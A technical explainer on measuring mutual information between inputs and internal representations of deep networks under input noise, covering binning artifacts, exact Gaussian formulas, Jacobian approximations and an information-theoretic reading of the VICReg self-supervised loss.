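# Estimating mutual information between inputs and internal representations of deep networks under input noise

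## What does mutual information measure in a network, and why does it need noise?

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when you learn the value of another. In a deep neural network, which passes its input through a stack of layers, it can measure how much information a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) contains about the input.

An ordinary network is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same activations (the numbers its units output). The mutual information between the input and a layer of such a network is usually infinite, or else a constant unrelated to what the network learned. To get a useful number, researchers add random noise or assume some, so the result also depends on the kind and amount of noise.

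Much of the interest in mutual information comes from the information bottleneck, the idea of Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek (1999) that a good representation keeps what helps to predict the label and drops as much else as possible. Tishby later argued that deep networks learn this way, and said in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". Testing his claim requires measuring how much information each layer keeps.

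### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes separate values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. Base 2 gives bits, and one bit is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. A variable with n equally likely values has entropy ln n, the most that n values allow. Mutual information is the part of the entropy that disappears when T becomes known:

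I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the average entropy left in X once T is known. The measure is symmetric in its two variables, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Relabelling either one makes no difference, so long as the relabelling is reversible.

Suppose X is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so H(X) = ln 4 = 1.386 nats. Let T₁ record only whether X is in the upper or lower half. Two equally likely values of X remain, with entropy ln 2, so I(X;T₁) = 0.693 nats, or one bit. If the record is wrong one time in ten, I(X;T₁) drops to 0.368 nats. If T₂ then copies this faulty record with the same error rate, I(X;T₂) is only 0.222 nats, and no further processing of T₂ can recover the lost information. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if X influences T₂ only through T₁, then I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂).

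Activations are usually continuous, and for a continuous variable with density p(t) the counterpart of entropy is the differential entropy,

h(T) = −∫ p(t) ln p(t) dt.

Differential entropy, h, can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length a has h = ln a, which is −0.693 for an interval of length one half. Multiplying the variable by ten adds ln 10 to h, although a change of units creates no information. As the interval shrinks to a point, h goes to −∞. The effect of rescaling cancels in the difference I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), so mutual information does not depend on the units.

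The formula with h is not safe to use when a pair of variables has no joint density. The general definition divides the range of each variable into finitely many cells, computes the discrete mutual information between the cells, and takes the supremum (least upper bound) over all such divisions. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) starts from this definition.

### A network as a chain of variables

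Write S for the clean input and X = S + σE for the input that the network actually receives, where E is Gaussian noise with unit variance and σ sets its size. Layer number ℓ turns the output of the layer before it into

T_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ T_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ), with T₀ = X.

Training adjusts the weight matrix W_ℓ and the offset vector b_ℓ. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately. T without an index is the layer under study, and β is the size of any noise at that layer. Many papers instead write σ for the noise, and work on the information bottleneck uses β for a trade-off constant.

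With σ = 0 the clean and the received input coincide, and I(S;T) equals I(X;T). Each layer depends on the input only through the previous layer, so the data processing inequality gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

The inequality permits a gradual loss of information with depth. In a deterministic network the loss generally fails to happen.

### Why the quantity degenerates

The best-known test case is the network in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). It has twelve binary inputs, and the paper treats all 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns as equally likely, so the entropy of the input is ln 4096, about 8.32 nats, or 12 bits. The hidden layers have 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units and use the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

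A layer of three units can hold as much information about the input pattern as the twelve inputs do. Tanh is strictly monotone and never sends two different numbers to the same value, so two patterns x and x′ collide in the first layer only if W₁(x − x′) is exactly zero. Weights drawn at random have probability zero of satisfying this equation for any of the 8,386,560 pairs of patterns. The same argument applies to every later layer. Distinct patterns therefore produce distinct activations, so T identifies the pattern and H(X|T) = 0. The mutual information is 8.32 nats in every layer, before, during and after training. Exceptions exist (with all weights at zero it would be 0), but they occupy zero volume in the space of weights.

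A tanh unit can map two different inputs to nearly equal outputs that are still distinct. For example, tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ by less than four billionths. In exact arithmetic that is enough to tell the inputs apart, and mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to do so.

For a continuous input X, the mutual information with a noiseless representation T is infinite whenever h(T) is finite. X determines T, so h(T|X) = −∞ and the difference h(T) − h(T|X) is infinite; *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) gives the short proof. The definition with cells gives the same result. If a unit's output has a continuous distribution, its range can be divided into k cells of equal probability. The input determines the cell, so the mutual information is at least ln k, and k can be arbitrarily large.

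The most general result is a theorem in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018). Under two conditions, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. First, part of the input distribution must have a continuous density. Second, the activation function must either have a strictly positive continuous derivative, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks distances only by bounded factors, as the leaky ReLU does. The theorem also covers layers wider than the input, whose activations lie in a lower-dimensional part of the available space and so have no density there.

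The theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This function can map whole regions of inputs to one point, so the mutual information can be finite. Amjad and Geiger show that the mutual information may then be piecewise constant in the weights, jumping when inputs merge or separate.

Without noise, the mutual information between the input and a representation is known to be either infinite or H(X), so the difficulty is not computational. Amjad and Geiger point out that estimating it from samples reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about the network.

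### Binning

Published curves nevertheless rise and fall during training, which in the early work is due to binning. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and replaced each activation by its interval, giving a rounded layer Bin(T). Because Bin(T) is discrete and a function of the input, I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)), which can be computed by running all 4,096 input patterns through the network and counting how many produce each value of Bin(T). Their curves rose and then slowly fell, which they took as evidence that training compresses the input, a claim that started a long dispute.

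Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, isolated the effect of binning in a single tanh unit with a Gaussian input and one weight w. As w grows from zero, the binned information first rises, because the activations spread over more bins, then falls towards one bit as they collect in the two outermost bins. The highest of the 30 bins starts at 0.933, which tanh reaches when its argument is 1.68, so all larger arguments share that bin. At w = 10, about 87 per cent of inputs fall in the two outermost bins. The true mutual information is infinite for every nonzero w.

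The fall also depends on where the bin edges lie. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the unit's input instead of its output, which packs the output bins tightly near −1 and 1, the fall disappeared in most layers of the full network. The network runs on unrounded numbers, so nothing in it makes one binning scheme more correct than the other.

As the bins get finer, the curves approach the right answer, which is a flat line. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, redrew the curves of the 4,096-pattern network for several bin sizes, and coarse bins gave widely different profiles. For the finest bins, of width 0.0001, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, read off about 8.3 nats, or ln 4096, for all five hidden layers in almost every epoch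 (one pass through the training data). Saxe and colleagues found the same at full machine precision. Most layers stayed at 12 bits, the same value in different units. Only the smallest layers lost any information, near the end of training, when tanh outputs came so close to ±1 that the computer rounded them off. I(X;T) itself stayed constant, so the rise and fall under coarse bins comes from the binning.

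The coarse curves roughly track clustering, because H(Bin(T)) drops when activations bunch into fewer cells. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that this is what the earlier experiments had measured. But even this rough measure fails in wide layers. In a network for handwritten digits whose third layer has 128 units, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit and still got about 9.21 nats in all layers throughout training. That is ln 10,000, the entropy of a uniform choice among 10,000 images, so almost every image had its own cell.

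Binning activations is legitimate when the network itself computes with the binned values. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained networks in which the hidden units under study output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such units holds at most d bits, so the mutual information is finite without noise. Few practical networks are like this, and for the rest the usual remedy is to add noise.

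### Where to put the noise

The noise is nearly always Gaussian and isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction. This choice is partly for convenience. Goldfeld and colleagues also wanted noise that affects all units in the same way, as equal-sized bins do, so that their results would be relevant to the binned curves.

The least intrusive option is to leave the network unchanged and add noise of size β to a copy of the activations when measuring. Saxe and colleagues did this in some of their experiments and described the drawbacks. The data processing inequality no longer applies between the measured layers, because the noise added to the first never reaches the second. If the second layer multiplies the first by ten, the same β blurs the second layer less, so it appears to hold more information about the input. The measurement also becomes sensitive to reversible rescaling.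 Halving the weight into a linear unit and doubling the weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers the measured information. Measurement noise is a soft version of binning, with β as the bin width, and the choice of β is just as arbitrary.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead add noise to every hidden unit's output during both training and use. Each layer then passes its noise on, the data processing inequality holds, and I(S;T) is a true property of the system. When one layer's noise is considered alone, each input becomes a Gaussian cloud around its noiseless activation, and the information falls as the clouds overlap. The objection is that this is a different network from the one people use, though the difference seems slight for small β. In the digit task, the noiseless network made 50 validation errors on average, against 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and about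 2,200 with β = 0.5.

Noise can also be added to the input while the network itself stays deterministic. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed adding a small amount of noise to the input patterns because mutual information is otherwise insensitive to the complexity of a function. This makes the clean input S different from the noisy input X. T is still a deterministic function of X, so I(X;T) is still infinite. But T depends on S only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(S;T) ≤ I(S;X), which is finite for any σ > 0 if S has finite variance. I(S;T) measures how much information about the clean input remains in the layer after signal and noise have passed through the same weights.

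Even with input noise, I(S;T) does not always depend on the weights. A tanh layer at least as wide as its input is reversible for almost all weights, so it loses no information and I(S;T) = I(S;X) however the layer was trained. The weights start to matter when a layer is narrower than its input, when ReLU units cut off part of their input, or when noise β is added to the representation as well as noise σ to the input.

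## What can be calculated exactly when inputs and noise are isotropic Gaussian?

Suppose the clean input S has d coordinates, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance s², and the network receives X = S + σE. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, and Gaussian entropies have a simple formula, so the information between the clean and the noisy input has one too:

I(S;X) = (d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²).

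The mutual information between S and X follows from the entropy of a Gaussian vector with d coordinates and covariance matrix Σ, which is ½ ln[(2πe)^d |Σ|]. The noisy input X has covariance (s² + σ²)I, where I is the identity matrix. Given S, only the noise is uncertain, and its covariance is σ²I. Subtracting the second entropy from the first cancels the factors of 2πe and leaves a mutual information of (d/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²). For a single coordinate, this is the classical result for a Gaussian channel, which *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) writes as ½ ln(1 + A), where A is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance.

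With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, each coordinate carries ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.805 nats. When the noise is much smaller than the signal, halving σ adds about ln 2 nats, or one bit, per coordinate. When the noise is much larger than the signal, each coordinate carries about s²/(2σ²) nats.

By the data processing inequality, this number is an upper bound on I(S;T) for every layer, regardless of the network's width, depth or training. The bound also holds for non-Gaussian inputs with the same average variance per coordinate, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance.

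For images of 784 pixels, with s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1,809 nats. If S is instead one of 10,000 equally likely images, I(S;X) cannot exceed ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats at any noise level. The two figures rest on different assumptions about where inputs come from, so a value of I(S;T) is hard to interpret without knowing which assumption applies.

The Gaussian model also shows where the infinity of the deterministic network has gone. Since T depends on S only through X,

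I(X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T|S).

The last term is the information that T contains about X beyond S, which is information about the noise. In a deterministic network with a continuous input, this term is usually infinite because the activations determine the noise to unlimited precision.

### A linear layer with both kinds of noise

Consider a layer without an activation function,

T = W(S + σE) + βZ,

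where Z is Gaussian noise with unit variance, independent of S and E. Any matrix W amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values λ₁, λ₂, and so on, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of W.

Rotating an isotropic Gaussian does not change its distribution. Both rotations therefore drop out, and the layer splits into separate channels, one for each singular value:

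Tᵢ = λᵢ(Sᵢ + σEᵢ) + βZᵢ.

The variance of Tᵢ is λᵢ²(s² + σ²) + β². Given Sᵢ, the variance is λᵢ²σ² + β². Half the logarithm of their ratio is the information in that channel, and the channels are independent, so their contributions add:

I(S;T) = ½ Σ ln[(λᵢ²(s² + σ²) + β²) / (λᵢ²σ² + β²)].

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state a more general formula, for a linear map A with any Gaussian input and noise: ½ ln(|AΣAᵀ + Σ_Z| / |Σ_Z|), where Σ is the covariance of the input and Σ_Z is the covariance of the noise in the output. The layer above is the case A = W, Σ = s²I and Σ_Z = σ²WWᵀ + β²I. The σ²WWᵀ term comes from the input noise, which passes through the weights, and the β²I term comes from the noise added to the representation.

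The numerical example uses s = 1, σ = 0.5, β = 0.1 and three channels with singular values 2, 1 and 0.1. The table gives the information in nats, with each entry rounded separately.

| Singular value | Input noise only | Representation noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.41 | 5.65 | 1.88 |

With input noise alone, the stretch multiplies signal and noise equally, so λ cancels and the mutual information in every channel is ½ ln 5. With representation noise alone, the signal is far above the noise in a strong channel but barely above it in a weak one. With both, the larger noise dominates each channel. Input noise has size λσ at the output, which exceeds β when λ is above β/σ = 0.2. The mutual information in the two strong channels is therefore close to its value with input noise alone, and in the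 weak channel it is close to its value with representation noise alone.

In the same layer, I(X;T) is 5.93 nats, of which 1.88 are about the clean input S and 4.05 are about the noise in it. About two thirds of the information in T about the received input is therefore of no use for identifying S. As β shrinks to zero, the information about the clean input rises to its ceiling of 2.41 nats, and the information about the noise grows without limit.

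With noise only in the representation, multiplying W by ten raises the mutual information from 5.65 to 12.21 nats, although the layer computes the same thing in different units. With input noise as well, the information rises only to 2.40 nats. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) discusses the same problem for a noisy linear map, where making the weights larger always increases the information, "which seems like cheating", and solves it by fixing the total variance of the outputs. Input noise also limits the information, because its effect on the output grows with the weights.

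The formula extends to any number of linear layers, because a product of matrices is a matrix. If noise enters at each layer, the noise from earlier layers passes through the later weights and the covariances add. For two layers, the signal passes through W₂W₁ and the noise covariance is σ²W₂W₁W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ + β²W₂W₂ᵀ + β²I. Saxe and colleagues used the version with only representation noise (β = 1) to follow deep linear networks during training. Their printed formula omits the factor ½ and the input variance, which was one over the number of input units. Both are needed to compute absolute values.

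### Networks that lose nothing

If β = 0, the formula for the linear layer reduces to (r/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²), where r is the rank of W. Every nonzero singular value therefore contributes equally, whether it is 2 or one millionth, and a singular value of zero contributes nothing. In the example, moving the third singular value from one millionth to zero would reduce the total from 2.41 to 1.61 nats. Training almost never produces an exact zero, so under input noise alone the information in a linear layer depends on the layer's shape and not on what it learned.

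The singular values cancel because applying any injective function to X preserves its mutual information with S. Let T = f(X), where f is injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output. T is a function of X, so I(S;T) ≤ I(S;X). Because f is injective, X is also a function of T, so I(S;X) ≤ I(S;T), and the two are equal. This holds even if S and the noise are not Gaussian and f is not smooth.

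The wide tanh layers mentioned earlier satisfy the condition, and so do leaky ReLU layers of the same shape if their weight matrices have full rank. No continuous function that maps inputs to fewer dimensions can be injective on all of them, so a narrow layer must map some different inputs to the same output. The amount of information lost is easy to calculate only for a linear layer, with or without an injective activation function after it. A sufficiently convoluted function can pack several coordinates into one number without losing information, for instance by interleaving their decimal digits.

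*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformer language models, the usual kind for generating text, are injective with probability one over their random starting weights. Different prompts therefore produce different final hidden states at the last token (the last word or word fragment), even though the model compresses prompts of any length into a vector of fixed size.

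The proof fixes two different prompts. If the activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, the distance between the prompts' final states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, so random initial weights have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final state. They then show that a gradient descent step with a step size between 0 and 1 cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training does not create collisions either. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

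The same group ran billions of comparisons on six models, including ones from the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, and found no two prompts with the same state. The distance between even the closest pairs was well above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. Collisions can still occur if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model), and the proof does not cover models that round their activations or use activation functions with kinks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, which relies on the last layer also being analytic.

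It follows that I(S;T) = H(S) for a random prompt S without noise, in both untrained and trained models. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings makes the input a set of continuous-valued vectors, one per token, and a single state vector has too few dimensions to be a continuous injective function of them. The state must therefore lose some information about the noisy input, and the theorem does not quantify the loss.

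### Smooth nonlinear networks

When a network is smooth but not linear, a straight-line approximation around each input brings back much of the linear formula. Let T = f(X) + βZ, and let u be one particular clean input. The Jacobian J(u) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at u, so it describes how the layer responds to small changes in the input. For small σ,

f(u + σE) ≈ f(u) + σJ(u)E.

Given S = u, the layer is then approximately Gaussian, with mean f(u) and covariance

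σ²J(u)J(u)ᵀ + β²I.

In a linear network, J is the weight matrix for every u, and the noise covariance is the one given earlier. In a nonlinear network, J varies from input to input. The chain rule gives J as a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions, so standard software can compute it.

Researchers in several fields use the same approximation. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) applies it one layer at a time and notes that the step through the weights, which turns a covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ, is exact. Only the activation function introduces an error. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) derives the Gaussian output for networks with leaky ReLU units and also allows random weights.

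The approximation yields the conditional entropy of a layer with k units,

h(T|S) ≈ average over u of ½ ln[(2πe)^k |σ²J(u)J(u)ᵀ + β²I|],

which one can compute by drawing clean inputs and averaging. A positive β matters here. Without it, a layer wider than its input has a covariance with determinant zero, and the entropy is −∞.

Mutual information also requires h(T), which the Jacobian does not give. Even if S is Gaussian, a nonlinear network makes the distribution of T non-Gaussian, and no general formula exists for its entropy. The entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance as T is an upper bound on h(T), and so gives an upper bound on the mutual information if h(T|S) is accurate. In wide layers with random weights, the approximations in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations* (2021) can replace sampling. Otherwise one has to estimate h(T) from samples.

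Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, avoided computing h(T) by writing the information as H(S) − H(S|T). They searched for the filters and response curves with which 100 model neurons transmit the most information about small image patches, with noise in both the input and the output. The entropy of the images, H(S), does not depend on the neurons, so they could ignore it during the search. They estimated H(S|T) by combining the local Gaussian approximation with a Gaussian description of the images and averaging over sampled patches and noise. This gives the information up to an unknown constant, which is enough to compare two sets of neurons on the same images but not to calculate its value in nats.

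### Where the approximation fails

How small σ must be for the Jacobian approximation to be accurate depends on how quickly the slope of the network changes. A single tanh unit with weight 1, s = 1 and β = 0 is a good test because it is injective, so the exact information is I(S;X). Its exact conditional entropy is h(X|S) plus the average log slope at the noisy input X, whereas the Jacobian approximation uses the slope at the clean input S. Since X is more spread out than S, it falls more often on the flat parts of the curve, so the approximation makes the conditional entropy too large and the information too small. The information is too small by about 0.006 nats out of 2.31 at σ = 0.1, and by about 0.15 out of 0.80 at σ = 0.5.

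ReLU units cause a different error, because their slope jumps at zero. If the clean input to a ReLU unit is −0.1 and σ = 0.5, the slope is zero, so the approximation predicts that input noise has no effect. But the noise switches the unit on 42 per cent of the time, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.26. If the clean input is +0.1, the approximation predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 and the true value is 0.33. The error at −0.1 matters more for information. With β = 0.1, the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.28, which can understate that unit's conditional entropy by as much as a nat and so overstate how well T identifies the input.

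Leaky ReLU networks are linear within regions, and Adams and Venturi note that the approximation is exact as long as the perturbation does not move any unit across its kink. Gaussian noise always has some chance of doing so, but they report from earlier work that the statistics stayed accurate for fairly large input perturbations. This is good evidence for means and covariances, but entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so an error that barely changes a covariance matrix can be large in nats if it falls in a direction where the variance is tiny. The problem worsens with depth and repetition. When Adams and Venturi repeatedly fed a network's output back in as its input, propagating a single Gaussian became unstable, and they replaced it with a method based on resampled particles.

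Linearising the network once, around the average input, also removes saturation from the model, so the linear formula can overestimate the mutual information. For a tanh unit with weight 10, s = 1, σ = 0 and β = 0.1, the linear formula gives 4.61 nats. But tanh stays between −1 and 1, so its output has variance at most 1, and with noise of that size the mutual information cannot exceed ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats. In a model of a strongly amplifying biochemical signalling system, *Mutual Information Rate* (2025) found that linearising around the operating point always gave too high an information rate and showed no saturation, whereas fitting a Gaussian to simulated data always gave too low a rate.

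The fitted Gaussian comes out low because it captures only linear dependence. For jointly Gaussian variables A and B, the information is ½ ln(|Σ_A||Σ_B| / |Σ_AB|), where Σ_AB is their joint covariance. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies this formula to network states and notes this limitation. When S is Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on I(S;T), but the bound can be very loose. If T = |X|, for example, its covariance with S is zero, so the formula gives zero nats. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the true information is at least 1.61 nats, because X carries 2.31 nats about S and removing its sign loses at most ln 2.

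### When the inputs are not isotropic

Real inputs are far from isotropic. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an image varies a great deal in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. If S is Gaussian with variances v₁, …, v_d along its principal components (the perpendicular directions in which its coordinates are uncorrelated), the ceiling becomes

I(S;X) = ½ Σ ln(1 + vᵢ/σ²).

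For a fixed total variance, this upper bound is largest when all the vᵢ are equal, so correlation between coordinates lowers it. With two coordinates and σ = 0.5, the bound is 1.61 nats for variances of 1 and 1, and 1.24 nats for variances of 1.9 and 0.1.

The direction in which a layer looks now matters as well. With isotropic inputs and input noise alone, a single linear unit carries 0.80 nats whichever way its weights point. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, a unit that reads the strong direction carries 1.08 nats, and a unit that reads the weak one carries 0.17. The rotations no longer drop out of the linear-layer formula, which becomes

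I(S;T) = ½ ln(|W(Σ + σ²I)Wᵀ + β²I| / |σ²WWᵀ + β²I|).

Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that their linear experiments could not test whether a network favours the directions with the most variance, because their inputs had the same variance in every direction. If the input noise has unequal variances, a reversible linear map can first make it isotropic. This leaves the information unchanged and moves the unequal variances into the signal.

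In natural images, the signal-to-noise ratio varies widely between directions. Karklin and Simoncelli added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to pixels with a variance of 1, a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels. Because the pixels are correlated, some directions in their patches had ratios above 40 decibels. The Gaussian formula gives about 1 nat per direction at 8 decibels and more than 4.6 nats above 40 decibels. An isotropic model with the same pixel variance would give their 256-pixel patches about 254 nats, which is too high because it ignores the correlations.

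Unequal variances also change which weights are best. When noise is added only to the representation and the total output variance is fixed, the linear map that preserves the most information separates the principal components and rescales them to equal variance, as *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* shows. This amplifies the weak components, which helps only if they contain little noise, because any input noise is amplified too. Karklin and Simoncelli found that at substantial noise levels their best networks ignored part of the input space and encoded the part with the most signal. *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics* notes, for a model of the retina, that with nonlinear units the effect of input noise depends on the stimulus, unlike the effect of output noise.

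The exact formula still works with measured covariances. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured the covariance of the input patches at four layers of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, and treated the patches as Gaussian. They compared each layer's trained filters with random ones, leaving out the activation function, scaling both sets to the same output power and adding noise only to the output. In three of the four layers, the trained filters carried less information than the random ones at every noise level. In one of these layers, at the lowest noise level, the trained filters carried 206 bits and the random filters carried 261.

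But in two of those three layers, the trained filters gave better reconstructions of the patches when the noise was low. Reconstruction error depends mostly on the directions with high variance. In the information formula, however, doubling an already high signal-to-noise ratio adds about half a bit, however little the direction contributes to the picture. A set of filters that picks up many faint directions can therefore score higher on information and lower on reconstruction. Isotropic inputs have no faint directions, so this source of disagreement is absent.

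Real images are not Gaussian, so a covariance matrix only partially describes their distribution. The usual alternative is to treat the dataset itself as the distribution of S. Each example then produces a Gaussian distribution in the layer, and T is a mixture of these Gaussians, whose entropy has no closed-form expression.

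## Can a deterministic network be studied by treating each input as a small Gaussian?

Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *What Do We Maximize in Self-Supervised Learning?*, proposed keeping the network deterministic and putting the randomness in the data, by treating each training image as the centre of a narrow Gaussian. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in full in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*. They objected that earlier analyses assumed stochastic networks, while almost everyone trains deterministic ones. The proposal makes I(S;T) finite and helps to explain the form of one well-known training loss, but it is much weaker as a way to measure the information.

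That loss comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. A common method makes two altered versions, or views, of each image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give both views similar representations. The network could do this by giving every image the same representation, a failure called collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent collapse by pushing the representations of different images apart. VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) instead controls the statistics of a whole batch of representations.

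### The data as a mixture

Let S be one of N training images, chosen at random. Given S = xₙ, the received input X is Gaussian with mean xₙ and covariance Σₙ. In the simplest case Σₙ = σ²I, which is the isotropic input noise of the previous sections. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues prefer a covariance of low rank. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images lie near a curved surface in the space of all pixel values, and choose Σₙ so that the noise varies only along the surface near xₙ. They also assume that the Gaussians barely overlap, so that the density at any point comes almost entirely from one of them.

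Networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or max-pooling units are piecewise affine. They divide the input space into regions, and inside each region the network computes T = AX + b with a fixed matrix A (the Jacobian there) and a fixed vector b. If practically all of a Gaussian lies inside one region, its image under the network is another Gaussian, with mean f(xₙ) and covariance AₙΣₙAₙᵀ. The layer as a whole then follows the mixture

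T ~ (1/N) Σₙ N(f(xₙ), AₙΣₙAₙᵀ).

Both papers print the covariance as AᵀΣA, but the correct order is AΣAᵀ. A has one row per unit and one column per input coordinate, so AᵀΣA is undefined unless the two numbers are equal. With Σₙ = σ²I, the corrected covariance equals the σ²JJᵀ of the Jacobian approximation, which the papers fall back on for smooth activation functions.

The ceiling on I(S;T) is again ln N, which is 10.82 nats for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. If the output Gaussians stay apart, the information equals ln N whatever the network has learned. It falls only when the Gaussians of different images overlap, as they do in collapse.

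### From mutual information to the VICReg loss

Write T and T′ for the representations of the two views. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues want T to be informative about the other view. They write the quantity as I(Z;X′), but they condition on the centre of the second Gaussian and not on the noisy input, so it is the information about the clean second view, S′. A standard inequality gives

I(T;S′) = h(T) − h(T|S′) ≥ h(T) + E[ln q(T|S′)],

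where q is any conditional density one cares to choose. A wrong q never predicts T better on average than the true distribution does, which is why the inequality holds. The authors choose a Gaussian with unit variance centred on T′, then average over the noise in T′. For a layer of k units this works out to

I(T;S′) ≥ h(T) − (k/2) ln 2π − ½ E[‖μ − μ′‖² + tr Σ + tr Σ′].

Here μ and μ′ are the noiseless representations of the two views, Σ and Σ′ are the output covariances around them, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

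The 2023 paper has a different formula, which is wrong. The constant has the opposite sign, and ln|Σ| + ln|Σ′| appears where the traces should be. The appendix gets the logarithms by setting E[εᵀLᵀLε] equal to tr ln Σ, where Σ = LLᵀ and ε is standard Gaussian noise, but that expectation is tr Σ. Because ln|Σ| goes to −∞ as the noise shrinks, the supposed lower bound rises without limit. For a single unit with identical views and well-separated output Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.01, the true information is ln N, but the published formula gives ln N + 6.94 nats. The corrected formula gives ln N − 4.11, which is a valid lower bound but a loose one, because q has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.01.

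Most of the link to VICReg survives the correction. The VICReg loss is

(1/k) Σᵢ [α max(0, γ − √(Cᵢᵢ + ε)) + β Σ_{j≠i} Cᵢⱼ²] + η · (mean squared distance between paired representations),

where C is the covariance matrix of the representations in a batch, ε is now a small constant, and α, β, γ and η are settings. The last term, called invariance, corresponds to ‖μ − μ′‖² in the bound. The other two terms stand in for h(T). Since h(T) has no closed form, the authors replace it with the entropy of a single Gaussian with the same covariance, ½ ln|C| plus a constant. For a fixed total variance, |C| is largest when all its eigenvalues are equal, which makes C a multiple of the identity matrix. Raising the entropy therefore means raising the diagonal of C (the variance term) and shrinking everything off the diagonal (the covariance term).

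The match is quite close near the optimum. If every unit has variance 1 and the correlations are weak, ½ ln|C| ≈ −¼ Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ², the same sum of squares that VICReg penalises. The variance term fits less well. The entropy contains a sum of log variances, which is unstable when a variance is near zero, so the derivation uses the variances themselves. VICReg uses the standard deviation and stops rewarding increases beyond γ. The derivation does not determine γ or the relative weights. It also holds the covariance around each image fixed while optimising C, although training changes both.

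### An upper bound inside a lower bound

The single-Gaussian entropy is an upper bound on h(T). Substituting it into a lower bound gives a number that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The 2023 paper acknowledges that improving such a bound need not improve the original objective. The 2022 paper's conclusion calls the same step a "crude lower bound estimate", which contradicts the paper's derivation.

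The derivation assumes that the small Gaussians stay apart, and in that case replacing their mixture with a single Gaussian can cause a very large error. Suppose a layer has 10 units, each with a total variance of 1, and each of 50,000 images produces an output Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. The single-Gaussian entropy minus h(T|S) is 10 ln 100, or 46.1 nats, but the true information is at most ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. It would take about 10²⁰ Gaussians of that width to fill the space that one Gaussian of unit variance covers. The single-Gaussian estimate is accurate when the small Gaussians merge into one big Gaussian.

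Low-rank noise makes this worse. If the noise varies in fewer directions than the layer has units, each output Gaussian is flat, and finitely many of them together occupy zero volume. Then h(T) = −∞ and the lower bound is uninformative, while ½ ln|C| can stay finite because C also includes the spread between images.

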